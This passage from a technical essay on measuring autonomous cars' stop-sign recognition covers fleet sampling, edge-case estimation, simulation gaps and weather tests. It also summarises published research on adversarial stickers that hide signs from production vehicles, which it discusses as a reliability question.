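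Clips from triggers need a similar correction. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters, the triggers select 2,000, and reviewers find 50 misses among them. Those misses alone put the rate for the whole fleet at 0.5 in 10,000 or more, half of the illustrative target, and the other 998,000 encounters are still unchecked. To show that those add no more than another 0.5 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 60,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding a miss. That is twice the random sample that a company with no known misses would need, so the triggers do not reduce the work needed to support the claim. Each car should therefore also upload a small random share of its encounters, whether or not a trigger selects them.

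### How much a risk score helps

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, tested a way to choose which recordings to examine first. He asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for 15 to 25 conditions in which a car might miss pedestrians, then reduced the list by hand to six that simple software could recognise: night, people partly hidden by vehicles, small or distant people, blur, glare and crowds. Each condition had a weight, from 0.23 for partly hidden people down to 0.05 for blur, and a frame's score was the sum of the weights that applied to it.

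Hüger scored 1,000 frames from a public dataset and took the 200 with the highest scores. For comparison, he took 200 at random and 200 by a simple rule meant to represent an engineer's choice. He counted "critical failures", meaning frames in which at least one of the six conditions applied and the detector missed at least one pedestrian.

| Selection of 200 frames | Frames with a critical failure | Pedestrians missed |
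|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rule | 35.0% | 94.7% |
| Highest risk scores | 98.5% | 87.3% |

The rise from 34.0% to 98.5% follows largely from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a score of zero and could not count as critical failures, whatever the detector missed in them. Even if the detector failed in every frame, a random selection would contain only about 36.6% critical failures on average.

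This detector, the smallest version of a standard network, came close to that. It missed more than 95% of the pedestrians in the random set, so almost any frame with a pedestrian contains a failure. Choosing 200 frames at random from the 366 with a score above zero would probably have given about 93% (34.0 ÷ 36.6), so the ranking itself accounts for only the last few percentage points.

Another problem is that the frames with the highest risk had the lowest miss rate, as the last column of the table shows. Hüger explains that the detector had found somebody in more of these frames. Three of the six conditions depended on the detector's output, since software can only mark a person as small or hidden after detecting that person. A frame in which the detector missed everybody could therefore score only for darkness, blur or glare. A search for hidden stop signs would have the same problem if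 it relied on the detector's output, because it would leave out any sign hidden well enough for the detector to miss.

Hüger acknowledges this dependence and says the figures measure what the audit yields, not how robust the detector is. He also reports that the 1,000 frames included hardly any at night or with glare (two and three, going by his percentages), so the selection could not collect more of them. His rule of publishing the result in such cases and saying which conditions have too little evidence is a good one. A more convincing trial of the score would use a detector that rarely fails, take the conditions from human labels, and count every miss found per hour of review, including those in conditions nobody had thought of beforehand.

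### When to stop looking

A search for edge cases has no natural end, but a random sample of encounters contains a clue to how much is still undiscovered. Suppose reviewers sort 100,000 encounters into kinds, such as "sign on a gate" or "sign behind a parked van", and 40 of the kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking, is:

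**chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ encounters**

Here the estimate is 40 ÷ 100,000, or 4 in 10,000. If the 100,000 encounters are put in random order, the last one is the first of its kind only if its kind occurs nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 40 encounters in 100,000. The next encounter on the road has nearly the same chance of being the first of its kind, which is why the estimate works. The count of 40 could easily have been a dozen higher or lower by chance.

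The result is four times the illustrative target for misses, so the company cannot ignore the unseen kinds. The system may still meet the target, because it may recognise most signs of a kind that is new to the reviewers. Unseen kinds cause 0.4 misses in 10,000 encounters if the system recognises nine in ten of these signs, and 2 in 10,000 if it recognises half.

The company can use the same data to estimate how much it would gain by fixing every kind of failure it has found. Suppose the system missed 25 of the 100,000 signs, a rate of 2.5 in 10,000, and ten of those misses were each the only example of their kind. Even if the engineers fixed every kind in the sample perfectly, unseen kinds would still cause about 10 misses in 100,000 encounters, which would only just meet the target of 1 in 10,000. The company would therefore need to keep looking for new kinds of failure. If only one of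 the 25 misses had been the sole example of its kind, fixing the known problems would be a much better use of the time.

The estimate requires a random sample, so clips from triggers don't qualify. If test cars pass the same odd sign every morning, they will record it 20 times and its kind will no longer be among those seen once, so the reviewers should count each physical sign only once. The estimate also depends on how finely they divide the kinds. Nearly every sign will be new if they separate signs behind beech hedges from signs behind privet hedges, and hardly any will be if they treat all partly hidden signs as one kind. A sensible rule is to put two signs in the same kind if the engineers would expect one repair to help with both. The reviewers should settle the rule before they see which signs the system missed.

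### Whether the surprises run out

Koopman (2018) argues that for some systems the search for edge cases can go on for ever with almost no benefit. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, he asked his audience to imagine a car that has driven a billion test miles, with one dangerous surprise per million miles, and compared two explanations for those surprises. In the table, the numbers of surprises and of kinds of surprise seen once follow from his figures.

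| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | practically all | 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after every repair | no known surprises left | 1.01 million |

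The frequencies in the right-hand column have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare events are so numerous that together they matter. With these frequencies, a thousand successful repairs improve the car by 1%. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving such a car and fixing its failures may never make it safe enough, and that it also needs a way to detect when it has encountered something new.

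The two cars have equally bad records after a billion miles, but their Good-Turing estimates differ. The estimate in the right-hand column is 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which is Koopman's figure. A company can therefore measure directly whether it has this problem with stop signs, instead of inferring the answer from driving as a whole, where far more can vary than the appearance of one standard sign.

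Rarity makes training difficult as well as testing. The published version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) traces the safety problem to the rarity of critical events among a very large number of variables. The earlier preprint explains how this affects training. A network learns by averaging corrections computed from many examples. If only one example in a million bears on safety, the others contribute mostly noise. Under a simplifying assumption, training on the critical examples alone would reduce the variance of that average by a factor of a million. But it is difficult to know which examples are critical. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the network must also learn from near misses that ended well. For stop signs, this means collecting signs that the system recognised only just in time.

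Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion for Mobileye. In their simplified network, the training data needed to learn a rare case grows with the inverse square of its frequency, so a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. They also calculate that if error falls as slowly as it does in some language models, reducing it a hundredfold could take 10²⁰ times as much data.

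This probably overstates the difficulty for stop signs. In Mobileye's model, the noise that drowns out rare cases comes from common situations with several correct answers, such as a junction where a driver may choose either lane. A network that learns to drive by copying people is trained on many such situations. A separate sign detector learns from labelled examples, and nearly every example has one correct label. Mobileye also sells an alternative to simply collecting more data, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

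Koopman's calculation assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, which is the part of his argument most open to challenge. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 equally common families, and one repair fixes a whole family. Repairing the system after each of 1,000 surprises would then fix about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise from 1 million miles to 2.7 million. Meteor relies on one repair fixing many cases when it looks for the general weakness behind a failure. Koopman agrees that generalising helps, but reports that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant to fix, and suspects that end-to-end networks make this worse. A developer can test whether a repair helps with other signs of the same family.

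Another reply is that companies don't have to find every edge case. Koopman himself says in his recent article that the question is whether they can catch enough edge cases to live with the rest. He thinks they are easily a decade away from that, if they can get there at all. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge cases for carmakers, told Tech Brew that many carmakers have turned out to need accuracy nearer 99.997% than 99.9%. His company stands to gain from demand for more labelling, but rare cases do matter at that accuracy, because errors have to fall from 10 in 10,000 to 0.3 in 10,000.

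A company can also try to catch problems after release, before they hurt anyone. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a safety argument based on aggressively reporting unusual situations and near misses, and responding before a similar case causes a loss. This suits stop signs quite well, because many missed signs have no consequences. In the invented example used earlier to derive the target, one uncaught miss in a hundred meets another road user, so a company would have about a hundred warnings on average before that happened. But the company has to notice them, and missing a sign does not itself trigger a report from the car. Koopman and colleagues add that several edge cases may occur together. For example, if a city puts up a new type of temporary sign overnight, every car in the fleet could miss it on the same morning.

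Robotaxi companies also rely on remote staff whom a car can contact for help. Koopman regards them as essential, but the car must first detect that it cannot interpret the scene, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they were not trained for. Remote staff can therefore help with a sign that the car detects but cannot interpret, such as one held loosely at a crossing guard's side, but not with a sign that it fails to detect.

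### Keeping test cases out of training

Engineers can use a hard case, such as a stop sign partly hidden by a hedge, for training or for testing, but a recording they have trained on is no longer evidence that the network is reliable. Training has adjusted the network to that recording, so recognising the sign in it again doesn't show that the network would recognise a sign behind a different hedge.

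In Tesla's loop, the same wrong prediction leads to both a regression test and new training examples. Scores on any reused recordings, including these tests, improve faster than performance on the road, so measuring the miss rate requires recordings that played no part in the repair.

Before looking at the results, the company should randomly assign whole physical signs, rather than single frames, to training or testing, and keep together every recording any car has made of each sign. A sign in view for four seconds at 15 frames a second produces 60 nearly identical pictures. If a program randomly assigns 80% of all frames to training and 20% to testing, about 96% of the test frames will have an adjacent frame in the training set. Assigning whole neighbourhoods is safer still, since one road crew may have put up all the signs in a street in the same way.

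A comparison between versions can mislead even when the separation is perfect. Suppose 1,000 borderline signs are so difficult that any version of the software misses each of them half the time. The old version misses 500, and the company saves those as its hard cases. A new version that is no better will recognise about 250 of them, so it will seem to have fixed half of the failures. But it will also miss about 250 of the 500 signs that the old version got right, which the company did not save. To measure improvement, the tester has to run both versions on encounters selected without regard to either version's answers.

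For a rare kind of sign, a small held-out test set may be enough. Suppose a company has 40 recordings of signs on swinging gates, each from a different place, and sets aside 20. A perfect score on those 20 shows only that the miss rate for gates is below 14%. But if gates account for 1 encounter in 10,000, a miss rate of 14% would add only 0.14 misses per 10,000 encounters, about a seventh of the illustrative target. The same miss rate would be far too high for a kind of sign that accounts for 1 encounter in 100, because it would add 14 misses per 10,000 encounters, but the company should have no trouble recording more than 40 examples of a sign that common.

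## Tests with simulated weather, staged signs and tampered signs

A company may have 40 recordings of stop signs on swinging gates but none in fog. Encountering one on the road could take years, so engineers create the missing cases. They can build the whole scene in a simulator, add artificial weather to a real recording, or put up a real sign on a test track and wait for the right weather.

Adding simulated weather to recordings takes the least work of these tests. *Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* (2026) added simulated rain and snow to real video shot in clear weather, then ran the detector YOLOv8 on the result. Accuracy fell markedly, but less for signs with strong contrast and a simple shape, which favours stop signs. The labels from the clear video remain correct, so nobody has to label the signs again. However, the car still approaches at the speed its driver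 chose on a dry road.

### NIST's simulated stop signs

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST built their scenes entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. A simulated car drove at a steady 30 mph along a straight road towards a stop sign while five detectors processed the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two sizes of DETR. All five were trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, with no additional training for driving. To pass, a detector had to reach the average confidence of 0.75 described earlier by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

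The first set was the earlier grid of 972 combinations, which varied cloud, rain, fog, sun direction, sun height and the view of the sign. The sign was in plain view, slightly or more heavily hidden by a parked ambulance, or camouflaged by a fire engine behind it. The second set had 1,056 scenarios, which used the simulator's full range of weather and added trees, bushes, poles, pedestrians, graffiti and signs with an altered surface.

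Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects of the weather settings. As fog rose from zero to 67% of the simulator's scale, YOLOv8's confidence fell at every level of obstruction. Its results were least stable when dense fog coincided with the lowest sun. In the first set, the lowest sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the finding concerns darkness rather than glare. Vassilev and colleagues describe one later scenario with the same sun height as intense glare from straight ahead, but a real sun below the horizon could not shine into the camera.

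In clear conditions with nothing in the way, confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising as the car approached. The table shows the eight bad cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, clear day | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Ambulance, rain at night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
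| Ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun below the horizon | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the four ambulance cases, the weather made little difference. The detectors recognised the sign at about 13.5 metres on a clear day and only a metre or two closer in the worst mixture of rain, fog and darkness. The ambulance caused most of the delay, perhaps because it hid too much of the sign from further away. If so, a better detector would not help much, and the car would need a map or have to slow down for the junction.

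The tree case failed differently. Confidence was almost high enough at the deadline, rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell again. With the altered sign on a clear day, confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 within 3 metres, and all five detectors gave the low value. Agreement between detectors trained on the same photographs is only weak evidence that they are right.

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres. They call this run unsafe because of the drop, but it would pass a test that required steady recognition only from the stopping distance onwards, which is about 6 metres at that speed. The 25 mph run clearly failed, because the detectors reported nothing until the car was inside its stopping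 distance of 19 metres, and confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

The real runs therefore showed the same kinds of failure as the simulated ones, but two runs can't show that the simulator gets the distances or frequencies right. Vassilev and colleagues call their comparison qualitative. They add that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is simplified, and that its cameras stay sharp at speeds where real ones blur.

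These tests do not establish a failure rate for a real car, partly because the detectors worked without a tracker, lidar or map. Vassilev and colleagues say that a significant portion of the scenarios went well, but they do not say how many failed. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because 648 of the first 972 scenarios had fog and 729 had an obstructed or camouflaged sign, far higher shares than on any ordinary road. Their study is most useful for choosing which conditions to cover in real tests.

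### Letting a program search for failures

Vassilev and colleagues consider their decision to test every combination a basic limitation, because it prevented them from using finer steps or adding more factors. They suggest sampling at random, or focusing the search on conditions that have already caused problems.

Adaptive stress testing is a search of this kind. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the task as finding the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure:

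**maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), provided that sₜ is a failure**

Here s is the state of the simulated world at each step, and a is a disturbance that the search program chooses, such as a gust that moves a branch. The simulator starts the scene and advances it one step at a time. After each step it returns the probability of what happened and whether the system has failed. The search program uses these results to choose disturbances for the next run, so it gradually finds failures that are more likely to occur.

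*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a simulated car with noisy sensors that was approaching a pedestrian crossing. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) applied it to perception by removing points from lidar scans until the software lost an object. The method found more failures than random search, and failures that were more likely to occur.

The most probable failure is an example, and its probability is not the failure rate. Imagine a branch beside a stop sign. The camera gets ten looks at the sign before the deadline, and in each look the branch covers the sign with probability 0.1. The system misses the sign if the branch covers it in four or more looks. In the most probable failure, it covers the sign in exactly four, for instance the first four:

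**0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000**

But the branch can cover four looks in 210 ways, and it may also cover five or more. All these sequences together have a probability of 1.3%, about 240 times that of the single sequence.

The search also tends to find failures that no system could have avoided and to rediscover the same types, as Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search. For stop signs, engineers could give the search no credit for a school bus stop arm that swings out too late for any car to stop, and less credit for repeated failures caused by the same branch.

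### When a search gives a probability

Rare-event simulation methods, such as the importance weighting described earlier for real encounters, do estimate a failure rate. In the branch example, the tester could raise the chance of cover in each look from 0.1 to 0.4, so that 62% of the simulated runs end in a miss. A run with four covered looks then gets a weight of 0.044. The weighted average miss rate is still 1.3%, but the tester needs far fewer runs to estimate it well.

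Another method, splitting, suits failures that develop by degrees. The tester simulates 1,000 random approaches and finds that in the worst 10% the system recognises the sign only within 80 metres. Starting from those, a program makes small random changes to the conditions. It keeps the new approaches in proportion to how common they would be in use, and only if recognition is still that late. It generates another 1,000 approaches in this way and again selects the worst 10%. If the limits after successive rounds are 80, 65, 52 and 43 metres, and 43 metres is the stopping distance, then:

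**miss rate ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000**

This takes about 4,000 simulated approaches. If the tester had simulated that many at random, the system would most likely have missed none of the signs.

Both methods give a probability because they keep track of how far the test departs from ordinary conditions. An adaptive search that reports only the worst cases it finds can't give one. But the probability is of a miss in the simulator, and it depends heavily on the inputs. In the example, the miss rate rises from 1.3% to 12% if the branch covers the sign in two looks out of ten instead of one. For the estimate to hold on real roads, the simulated leaves must also affect the detector in the same way as real ones.

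### Whether simulated images predict real results

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can give misleading results. It can be easier than the real world, so that failures never appear and the company gains false confidence, or it can produce failures that would not happen on the road, which waste engineers' time.

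Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the road. About three-quarters of them tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 measured it with more than one type of metric, such as the similarity of sensor data and the behaviour of the driving system. They warn that making a simulation more realistic does not show that tests in it give the same results as tests on the road.

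A common first step is to compare simulated images with real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real images with simulated ones and with mixed reality, in which a program draws virtual objects into a real scene. It used 800 images of each kind and 12 measures of camera similarity. Measures like these can locate a difference, such as a wrong colour or a displaced edge, but a separate test is needed to show whether the difference matters to a particular detector.

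Matching outputs on real and simulated images may not be enough to show that simulated tests can replace real ones. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, asked whether a network that gives the same answer for a real image and its synthetic copy also relies on the same parts of the picture. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of what the answer depended on.

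They compared these maps for real street scenes and for copies made by ten image generators. Of the three networks they tested, one steered the car, one marked the drivable road and one found lane lines. For all three, the similarity of the maps was at most weakly related to how similar the outputs were or how similar the images looked. In a control test with a planted difference, the difference showed in the maps even though the outputs matched.

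Safaei and colleagues did not test sign detectors, and they limit their conclusions to the networks and images they used. But the same thing could easily happen with stop signs. If every stop sign in a simulator stands on the same pole beside the same white line, a detector may rely on the pole and the line. It would then recognise a sign behind a hedge in the simulator but miss one on a real road.

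Engineers can check a simulator directly by filming real approaches to signs in varied conditions, rebuilding each one in the simulator with the same sign, speed and weather, and running the same software on both. They should compare the results approach by approach, as in this invented example with 200 approaches.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the real recordings | 20 | 20 |
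| Misses in simulation | 20 | 20 |
| Approaches missed in both | 18 | 2 |
| Real misses that the simulation hid | 2 | 18 |
| Simulated misses that did not happen in reality | 2 | 18 |

Both simulators give the correct miss rate of 10%. But simulator B is no better than chance at predicting which signs the system will miss, since a random choice of 20 approaches would include two of the real misses on average.

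The number of real approaches also limits what the comparison can prove:

**real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + share of approaches in which only the real run is a miss**

If there are no hidden misses in 300 paired approaches, the last term could still be as high as 1%, which is 100 times the illustrative target of 1 in 10,000. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 real approaches, and with that many the company could test the system directly. A million simulated encounters can't make up for the missing real ones unless the assessor assumes that the simulator stays accurate where nobody has checked it. Simulation is better suited to comparing software versions and choosing which conditions to stage or drive next.

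Published comparisons for signs are still small. In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026) physically staged and filmed 15 of their synthetic disturbances, in what they call a preliminary experiment. The synthetic and physical versions fooled the detector at rates that differed by 2.5%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If that means percentage points and they used a standard test, the true gap could be anywhere from about −1 to +6 points, and a 6-point gap would mean a difference of 600 encounters in 10,000.

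### Real rain and snow on a test track

Physical tests avoid unrealistic images but give the tester less control over the conditions. Rahman, Liu and colleagues tested automatic emergency braking on a track in Canada for *ADAS Reliability against Weather Conditions*. They waited for natural rain and snow because a moving car needs a run of several hundred metres, and weather chambers are usually too short for that. They made 131 runs with a 2021 Toyota RAV4 and a 2021 Volkswagen Jetta, 78 of them in precipitation. The targets were an inflatable car and dummies of an adult and a child, so the results concern obstacles rather than signs.

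They analysed 21 of the runs, all with the Toyota at 60 km/h. They left out the Jetta's results because the lidar they had fitted to measure distance kept failing.

| | Stationary target | Car moving ahead at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 14 | 7 |
| Conditions | Wet or snow-covered road, day or night | Sunny, with snow on the road in one run |
| Target | Child dummy in 11 runs, adult in 1, car in 2 | Car |
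| Distance at which the car warned the driver | 17.5–28.7 m | 27.9–31.7 m |
| Collisions, actual or judged certain | 14 | 1 |

The poor emergency braking in bad weather may be due partly or wholly to the targets, which also differed between the two groups in the table. A child dummy is smaller than a car, and a car that is moving away leaves more time to brake. In 12 of the 14 runs with a stationary target, the test driver steered away for safety before any automatic braking, and Rahman and colleagues judged that a collision would otherwise have followed.

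In two of the nine daytime runs in snow, the car gave no warning at all. In two other runs, on a slightly wet road with good visibility, it started braking about 20 metres from a stationary car and hit it. Stopping from 60 km/h under full braking takes about 19 metres even on dry asphalt with good grip, so it had almost no margin. The one collision in sunshine happened on snow. The car began braking only slightly later than in the dry runs, and Rahman and colleagues attribute the crash mainly to control on the slippery road rather than to perception.

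They also ran an ordinary detector on their own camera to record when the target became recognisable. In the seven sunny runs, all with excellent visibility, it first recognised the car ahead at distances from 34 to 158 metres. They suspect that the direction of the sunlight caused part of this variation. "Sunny" was therefore too broad a description of the conditions.

A stop-sign test can keep other differences out of a weather comparison by leaving one sign in one place and repeating the same approach at the same speed in sunshine, rain and snow. The tester should log the sun's position and the visibility for each run. A portable sign, a potted hedge and a volunteer in a high-visibility jacket would cover several of the hard cases. Repeating the test with a second sign of a different age would show whether the results depend on the first sign.

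### Signs that somebody has altered on purpose

In 2018, researchers showed that stickers with a calculated pattern could stop a detector from recognising a real stop sign that a person could still read easily. They tested research software, not cars on sale. Other groups later developed patterns designed to make software miss a sign or report one that isn't there.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of the published hiding methods on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not reveal which result belonged to which model. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, which made five functions to attack. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they calculated their patterns on two public detectors. They tried each of the 30 combinations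 of method, detector and function three times.

In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, which used the car that could read both kinds of sign, the pattern hid the stop sign in all three runs. No pattern hid a speed limit from any car. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar research software.

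Three runs give only a rough estimate of how often a pattern works. A pattern that works in all three might work only 37% of the time in the long run, and one that fails in all three might still work up to 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues also drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and they recorded what the dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked. The experiment proves that a published method can defeat a production car's stop-sign display, but it does not prove that the other functions are safe.

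### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so much worse on real cars. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas a tracker typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work during the whole approach. It makes faking a sign easier, because one false recognition is enough. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works in each stretch with probability x. Wang and colleagues then calculate:

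**chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ**

**chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ**

| Stretches in the approach | Hiding succeeds, if x = 50% | False sign succeeds, if x = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

This reasoning was applied to measurements of the three hiding methods. One method worked in 57% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was only 6.6%. The other two fell from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%.

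The formula treats the stretches as independent, which is doubtful, because the same pattern on the same sign in the same light may fool the detector at every distance or at none. The results on real cars look more like this all-or-nothing case, since each combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. The car that missed the stop sign was one of the three with memory, so memory did not protect it. The only other car that could read stop signs had no such memory, yet it withstood all the attacks.

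Memory has the same two effects on accidental errors. It helps when a lorry hides a sign the car has already recognised. But it also turns a brief false report into a lasting one, so the car could brake because the detector mistook a red advertisement for a stop sign in a few frames. Memory could also be wrong about a sign that changes. When a road worker turns the stop face away, the car has to forget the stop sign before passing it. A tester should therefore score the remembered output and include signs that change during the approach.

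### What a reliability claim can say about tampering

A random sample of 30,000 encounters measures how well the system handles the signs found in ordinary driving, but an attacker chooses patterns deliberately. If one pattern in a million would defeat the system, a random test will almost certainly miss it. An attacker could find it by trying patterns in private on a car of the same model, and then put it on any sign.

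The resulting misses would also cluster. If someone puts a pattern that makes cars miss the sign on one of a city's 10,000 stop signs, and all the signs have equal traffic, the fleet's miss rate rises by 1 in 10,000, which equals the entire illustrative target. All the extra misses happen at one junction, and every car with the same software makes the same mistake there. The past frequency of such attacks is a poor guide to the future, because a single publicised success could change it within days.

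Ordinary vandalism is different because a random sample includes it, so a tester should count vandalised signs like any other damaged ones, without guessing the motive. Natural damage may be as serious as deliberate attacks. When Joshi and colleagues tested signs and traffic lights together, dirt, graffiti and plants fooled their detector 31.2% of the time, and synthetic attack patches fooled it 34.7% of the time.

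For deliberate attacks, the company can report what it tried. An illustrative claim might read:

> The limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters covers signs with graffiti, stickers or damage at the rate found in the random sample, but not signs altered to deceive the software. In separate daytime track tests at 30 mph, the system recognised the sign in all 30 approaches for each of the 12 patterns on the attached list.

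If the software recognises the sign on all thirty approaches, the chance that a listed pattern fools it under those conditions is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This result doesn't cover patterns that aren't on the list. The company should include patterns that its own specialists have designed with full access to the software, since patterns copied from published papers may fail only because they target a different detector. It also has to repeat the tests after retraining the software.

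A map gives broader protection for permanent stop signs because it does not depend on the sign's appearance. But it can't show that a temporary sign is fake, because a real temporary sign would also be missing from the map.

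## From recognition errors to what the car does

Two detectors with the same recall by frame can have very different miss rates, as in the example of the invented systems A and B. Suppose a detector recognises stop signs in 90% of frames, each sign is in view for 30 frames before the deadline (two seconds at 15 frames a second), and one detection is enough to make the car brake. If the detector fails in random frames, it misses a sign only by failing in all 30, which has a probability of 0.1³⁰, too low for this ever to happen in any fleet. If it instead recognises nine out of ten signs in every frame and the tenth in none, it misses 10% of encounters, 1,000 times the illustrative target of 1 in 10,000.

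### Why missed frames come in runs

Real detectors fall between these extremes. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which persist from one frame to the next. A branch that covers the sign now will probably still cover it a fifteenth of a second later. The paper therefore models each object as either "detectable" or not, with a fixed probability of switching between frames.

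In the simplest version, the detector always succeeds when the sign is detectable and always fails when it isn't. Let signs be undetectable in 10% of frames, and let q be the chance that an undetectable sign is still undetectable in the next frame. Then:

**miss rate over 30 frames = 0.1 × q²⁹**

| q | Average run of missed frames | Misses per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random misses) | 1.1 | practically none |
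| 80% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 47 |
| 99% | 100 | 747 |
| 100% | the whole approach | 1,000 |

Recall is 90% in every row. Runs of missed frames that average only five frames, a third of a second, are enough to exceed the target. A tester should therefore record how long these runs last as well as how many frames the detector misses.

Random misses can also cause trouble if the planner needs the sign to stay recognised. The earlier example rule allows three missed frames in a row. With random misses and 90% recall, four or more missed frames in a row occur in about 24 of every 10,000 stretches of 30 frames. A tracker can bridge such gaps, but only up to a limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the case of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.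 If misses are random, the chance that the detector fails in 14 given frames is 10⁻¹⁴. If q, the chance that one miss is followed by another, is 80%, it is about 55 in 10,000.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) discusses whether identifying an object in 59 of 60 frames should count as a failure, and argues that sensing failures matter only if they could lead to a safety incident. That is reasonable for one missed frame. But if the car recognises a sign too late at an empty crossroads, the error should still count, because otherwise the number of failures would depend on who else was on the road.

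### What late recognition does to the stop

When recognition comes late, the planner has to brake harder, and if it comes too late, the car cannot stop in time. The table assumes a speed of 30 mph, a one-second delay before the brakes act, and a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75.

| Distance to the line at first recognition | Braking needed | Speed at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.9 m/s² | 0 |
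| 40 m | 3.4 m/s² | 0 |
| 30 m | 5.4 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 m | More than the tyres can provide | About 20 mph |
| 10 m | The brakes have not yet acted | 30 mph |

A car that recognises the sign at 30 metres can still stop for it, but may surprise the driver behind. A single recall figure counts all five rows as successes. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) describes the same problem with detecting vehicles. A detector that finds two of the four vehicles in a picture has a recall of 50%, whether it missed the nearest two or the furthest two. The paper proposes reporting recall separately by collision risk. For stop signs, the equivalent is to report how many the system recognises in time for gentle braking, how many in time only for hard braking, and how many too late.

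*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models the consequences of perception failures at different stages of a car's approach to a junction. In the model, failures that began when the car needed to brake fast led only to serious accidents, and failures in other braking states led only to minor ones. Two systems with equal miss rates can therefore cause different amounts of harm if one fails mostly on fast roads.

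### When a map backs up the camera

Suppose the camera misses 1 sign in 1,000 and the map lacks 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, both occur for 1 sign in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01), which is ten times better than the illustrative target.

But the signs missing from the map may be mostly temporary ones, such as those at road works, which are also harder for the camera. If the camera misses 2% of them, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000. That is 20 times the first answer and twice the target. The camera's overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000:

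| In 100,000 encounters | Sign on the map | Sign not on the map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Camera misses | 80 | 20 | 100 |

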